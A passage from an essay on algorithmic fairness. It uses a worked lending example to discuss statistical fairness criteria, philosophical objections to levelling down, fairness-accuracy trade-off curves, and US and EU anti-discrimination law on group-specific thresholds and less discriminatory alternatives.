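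The algorithm seems perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact about each person, and predicts as well as anyone could. Yet it violates balance of scores, equalised odds and equality of opportunity, even though the base rates are equal. Of the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups must hold in this setting. He treats the case as a counterexample and concludes that the other ten are not necessary for fairness.

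In reply to the objection that nothing is at stake in guessing coin flips, Hedden says we could attach prizes to the predictions and still find no unfairness based on room. He also admits that rooms differ from races and sexes, which have a history of oppression and influence people's behavior and records.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply in which she and three colleagues argue that different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Unlike a coin's label, which describes that coin alone, a credit score describes how other people with similar records have behaved. An applicant can reasonably object to being judged by the conduct of others, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins might still be necessary for people. This difference is real, but it does not by itself show that equal error rates are the right response.

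Calibration's special place is also doubtful. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. The redlining example also shows that calibration isn't sufficient for fairness, and Hedden accepts that it may not be.

His conclusion concerns predictions more than decisions. If a fair prediction leads to unjust results, he suggests changing the background conditions or what people do with the prediction, and he mentions different thresholds for different groups as one option. He compares this to a city that cuts income tax for low earners instead of abandoning a congestion charge. A lender could therefore accept his argument about scores and still choose to equalise its decisions across groups.

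### Unequal errors as a warning sign

Hedden also allows that a violation may be evidence of unfairness. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) uses this idea to defend error rates as a measure of fairness. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how we act, so she favours comparing the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups.

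In ProPublica's data, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. For the lender's unconstrained rule, it is 8.6 in group A and 1.2 in group B, so a defaulter in A is 8.6 times as likely to get a loan as a repayer in A is to be refused one. The ratio matters because it appears to show how a decision maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. A court that tolerates many false alarms about one group to avoid missing a reoffender may be placing less value on that group's liberty.

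However, the ratio can differ without any such difference in values. It is 3 in Hedden's room A and 1 in room B, and the lender uses the same threshold for everyone. Hellman therefore says that an unequal ratio gives us reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself unfair. We have reason to suspect it because the data may be biased or the algorithm may compound an earlier injustice.

This defence treats unequal errors as a warning sign, so the natural response is to investigate their cause. The trade-off curve instead measures the utility lost by adjusting thresholds until the errors match. That adjustment would remove the warning sign and might leave the cause in place. Hellman prefers to improve accuracy, which she thinks designers can sometimes do by letting an algorithm use race to decide which other traits are informative. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better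 for white defendants than for black ones.

### Equality by making one group worse off

Under equality of opportunity, the rule that loses the least utility is one that levels down, because it takes loans from people in A and gives no more to people in B. Philosophers have long objected to equality in general on the same grounds.

One answer is that the decision maker should collect better data instead. Baumann and colleagues accept this as a possibility but point out that differences between groups may persist in better data too, so some adjustment could still make a group worse off. Another answer is to keep the idea of equal claims and drop strict equality. They describe several alternatives, which give different verdicts on the lender if we measure each group's benefit by the share of its repayers who get loans:

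- Under *maximin*, which looks only at the worst-off group, the cheapest equal rule achieves nothing, because B's repayers stay at 78.3%.
- *Prioritarianism* adds up the benefits to both groups but gives the worse-off group extra weight. The equal rule does worse than no constraint whatever the weight, because A loses and B doesn't gain.
- *Sufficientarianism* requires a minimum level for every group. To get loans to at least 80% of repayers in B, the lender would have to approve about four people from B's lowest cell, at a cost of 2.4.

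The minimum of 80% costs less than equality of opportunity and takes nothing from A. If the lender instead spent the full 3.5 on extra loans in B, the share of B's repayers with loans would reach 80.8%. A gap of 13 points would remain, and most of the new borrowers would default. Whether extra loans in B are better than equality of opportunity depends on whether the gap itself is the problem or matters only because B's good borrowers are missing out. If it matters only for that reason, the objection to levelling down is persuasive. Someone who objects to the gap itself can accept that nobody in B gains and still think the lender should treat the groups alike, but they owe an explanation to the 11 good borrowers in A who lose their loans.

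### Choosing a point on the curve

A lender that decides to give up some utility to narrow the gap still has to choose how far to narrow it. It can start by translating the slope of the curve into effects on people. In the lending example, closing one point of the gap lowers utility by 0.22, which corresponds to refusing about 1.1 people in A, of whom 0.67 would have repaid. Where each further point requires a larger loss of utility, the lender should stop when the next loss would outweigh the benefit.

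Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about several measures of fairness and accuracy should assign a utility to each value of each measure, considered alone, and then combine these utilities in a weighted sum. The penalised objective with λ has this form.

The argument relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The argument's main condition is that if two lotteries over how an algorithm will turn out are equally good in expectation on every separate measure, they must be equally good overall. Given this condition, the overall value has to be a weighted sum of those measures.

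Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that two lotteries over people's welfare can look equally good in advance even though only one risks leaving somebody very badly off. Kinney answers that this objection is powerful when the utilities belong to real people, but that here they represent imaginary agents who each care about a single measure, and that nobody is wronged if one of these agents loses out.

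This reply isn't fully convincing, because a large fairness gap affects real people. When the lender was unsure about B's lowest cell, two rules had the same average gap, but the more profitable one risked a gap of 17 points. If disutility is proportional to the gap, a weighted sum ranks the more profitable rule higher. A lender worried about the 17-point gap can still use Kinney's framework by making disutility rise faster than the gap, for instance by squaring the gap.

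The theorem also leaves open the hardest question, which is how much weight each measure should get. The condition alone doesn't guarantee that the weights are positive. Kinney says that people should settle the weights through deliberation. He adds that another plausible condition, which applies only when one lottery is strictly better on every measure, doesn't lead to a weighted sum.

*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* offers stakeholders, such as judges, patients or lenders, a way to weigh fairness against accuracy. It derives eight fairness measures from three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to compare only people of similar estimated merit, and whether to count everyone or only those who are truly qualified. Stakeholders assign weights to these measures and to accuracy, and can negotiate a compromise. This makes their disagreements explicit,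 but the result depends on who takes part, and rejected applicants may have little say.

Some practitioners instead borrow the "four-fifths rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The lender's unconstrained rule fails this test because it approves 50% of B and 80% of A, a ratio of 0.63. The highest-utility rule that satisfies equality of opportunity just passes, with a ratio of 0.80. The lender might stop there, but *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the four-fifths rule isn't a legal test for establishing discrimination and often flags the wrong practices.

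Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend stating which consequences matter and choosing the policy that best achieves them, rather than choosing a point on this kind of curve. The 2023 version of their paper proves that, for a college that values both academic preparation and diversity, several fairness criteria, including a causal variant of equalised odds, almost always lead to policies that some other policy beats on both counts.

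The lending example shows how this approach differs from a constraint. Suppose society places an extra value v on each loan to a good borrower in B. Lending to B's lowest cell then becomes worthwhile when 0.2 × v is greater than 0.6, so v must be above 3. If v is lower, the lender changes nothing. Either way, the lender has no reason to refuse anyone in A unless its loans are limited, so the approach avoids levelling down. But someone has to choose v, which is no easier than choosing λ.

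### May an American lender use different thresholds?

Using a different threshold for each group meets either criterion with the least loss of utility, but this is often illegal in the United States. American law distinguishes between *disparate treatment*, which includes explicitly considering a protected characteristic, and *disparate impact*, in which a neutral policy disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification.

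Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, explicitly forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits creditors from considering these characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lower threshold for black applicants would almost certainly count as disparate treatment. Age is a partial exception, since a statistically sound scoring system may use it if age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over.

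Public bodies must also comply with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts examine any government use of race very strictly, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Hellman argued in 2020 that the law restricts designers less than many of them assume, because using a racial classification inside an algorithm only sometimes amounts to disparate treatment. In her examples, algorithms use race to make predictions more accurate, which is easier to defend than holding people with the same risk to different standards.

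Courts have been more willing to accept the use of sex in predictions. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about 55% of the time, compared with 65% for men, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and the state's Supreme Court approved this in 2016 because it made the scores more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, so the court didn't decide whether the practice violated equal protection.

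The ban on explicit group-specific thresholds may also be easier to evade than it looks, because an algorithm can learn to imitate them. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should treat such an algorithm as discriminating directly, since its decisions resemble those of the banned rule.

### What can a curve prove about alternatives?

A disparate-impact case usually has three steps, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* The plaintiff shows that a policy affects groups differently, for example by approving fewer women for loans. The defendant can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative*, a policy that meets the same need with a smaller disparity.

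Courts disagree about how good the alternative must be. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that some have required it to be "equally effective", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has suggested the looser standard of "comparably effective". The choice of standard would decide a case against the lender, because no other rule earns 68 and so none is equally effective, but one that earns 64.5 might be comparably effective.

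A trade-off curve seems to be ideal evidence for such a dispute if it measures the right disparity and includes only lawful rules, because it shows whether any of those rules could have done better. Legal cases typically compare selection rates, not true positive rates, so the curve should measure selection rates too. Excluding unlawful rules can change the result substantially. By giving up 3.5, the lender can narrow the gap in approval rates from 30 points to 12.4 with group-specific thresholds, but only to 27.5 if it has to ignore group membership.

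The outer curve that Wilms and Heitz describe is better for ruling out alternatives than for proving that one exists. If a firm's rule is already on the curve, no rule that uses the same information can be both more useful and less unequal. If the rule falls short of the curve, a better rule exists, but the firm may not be allowed to use it. Even showing that a rule is on the curve requires good estimates of each group's risk distribution, and a plaintiff could still argue that the firm should have collected different information.

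Real firms are often some way from any such limit. Laufer and colleagues emphasise that many models can be equally accurate and still select quite different people, so a firm may be able to reduce a disparity without losing utility. In their experiments, randomly generating alternative models sometimes produced one that did this on new data. They also prove that finding a fairer model with a given level of utility is computationally intractable in the worst case, but argue that this rarely prevents a useful search in practice.

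Measured performance alone can't show that a proposed model is an acceptable alternative to the original. Laufer and colleagues prove that if no two applicants are identical, some rule will have perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in the firm's old data and everyone in the new data. No sensible court would accept that rule as an alternative. But a plaintiff can design a model after seeing all the available data, which leaves no unseen people to test it on. Courts must therefore judge how well the model would work in future. Laufer and colleagues recommend a standard of reasonableness, under which courts would consider, among other things, whether the model is much more complicated than the original.

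Two newer methods try to make the search easier to assess. Wilms and Heitz describe one by Cen and colleagues (2025), which uses scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's performance, its size and the amount of training data) to test whether an alternative exists. An auditor needs test data, a small part of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the firm used. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, address when a firm can stop looking. As the firm retrains its model with different random starting points, their procedure calculates a limit on how much the disparity could fall with further retraining. The limit holds with high probability, so a firm could present it in court as evidence of a good-faith search. But it covers only the kind of retraining the firm tried, and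 a different kind of model might still do better.

### Federal changes since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped encouraging such searches. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on discrimination by recipients of federal funds.

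The order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII still contains the disparate-impact test and the provision on alternative practices. The Supreme Court also held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue employers and housing providers under federal law. Some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws.

The law on lending is less certain because the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending Regulation B to state that the Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The proposal would also prevent for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, an exception that lets lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. It would weaken the legal pressure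 to reduce disparities and remove one of the few lawful ways to offer group-specific loans.

### European Union law

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers employment and publicly available goods and services, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. A higher credit threshold for one ethnic group would fit this definition. The directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, so a lender that wanted to use different thresholds would need support in national law.

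Accurate statistics don't necessarily justify treating groups differently. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. The decision concerned sex and insurance, but it suggests that a lender couldn't defend group-specific thresholds merely by showing that they follow from the mathematics.

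A neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The necessity requirement partly serves the same purpose as the American search for alternatives. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, an electricity company placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice told the national court to consider whether less restrictive measures could have achieved the same aim. A trade-off curve of lawful rules could help answer that kind of question about an algorithm.

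The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and includes provisions on examining their data for bias. It doesn't prescribe balance, equality of opportunity or any other numerical criterion, and it doesn't specify how much utility a lender should give up to meet one.
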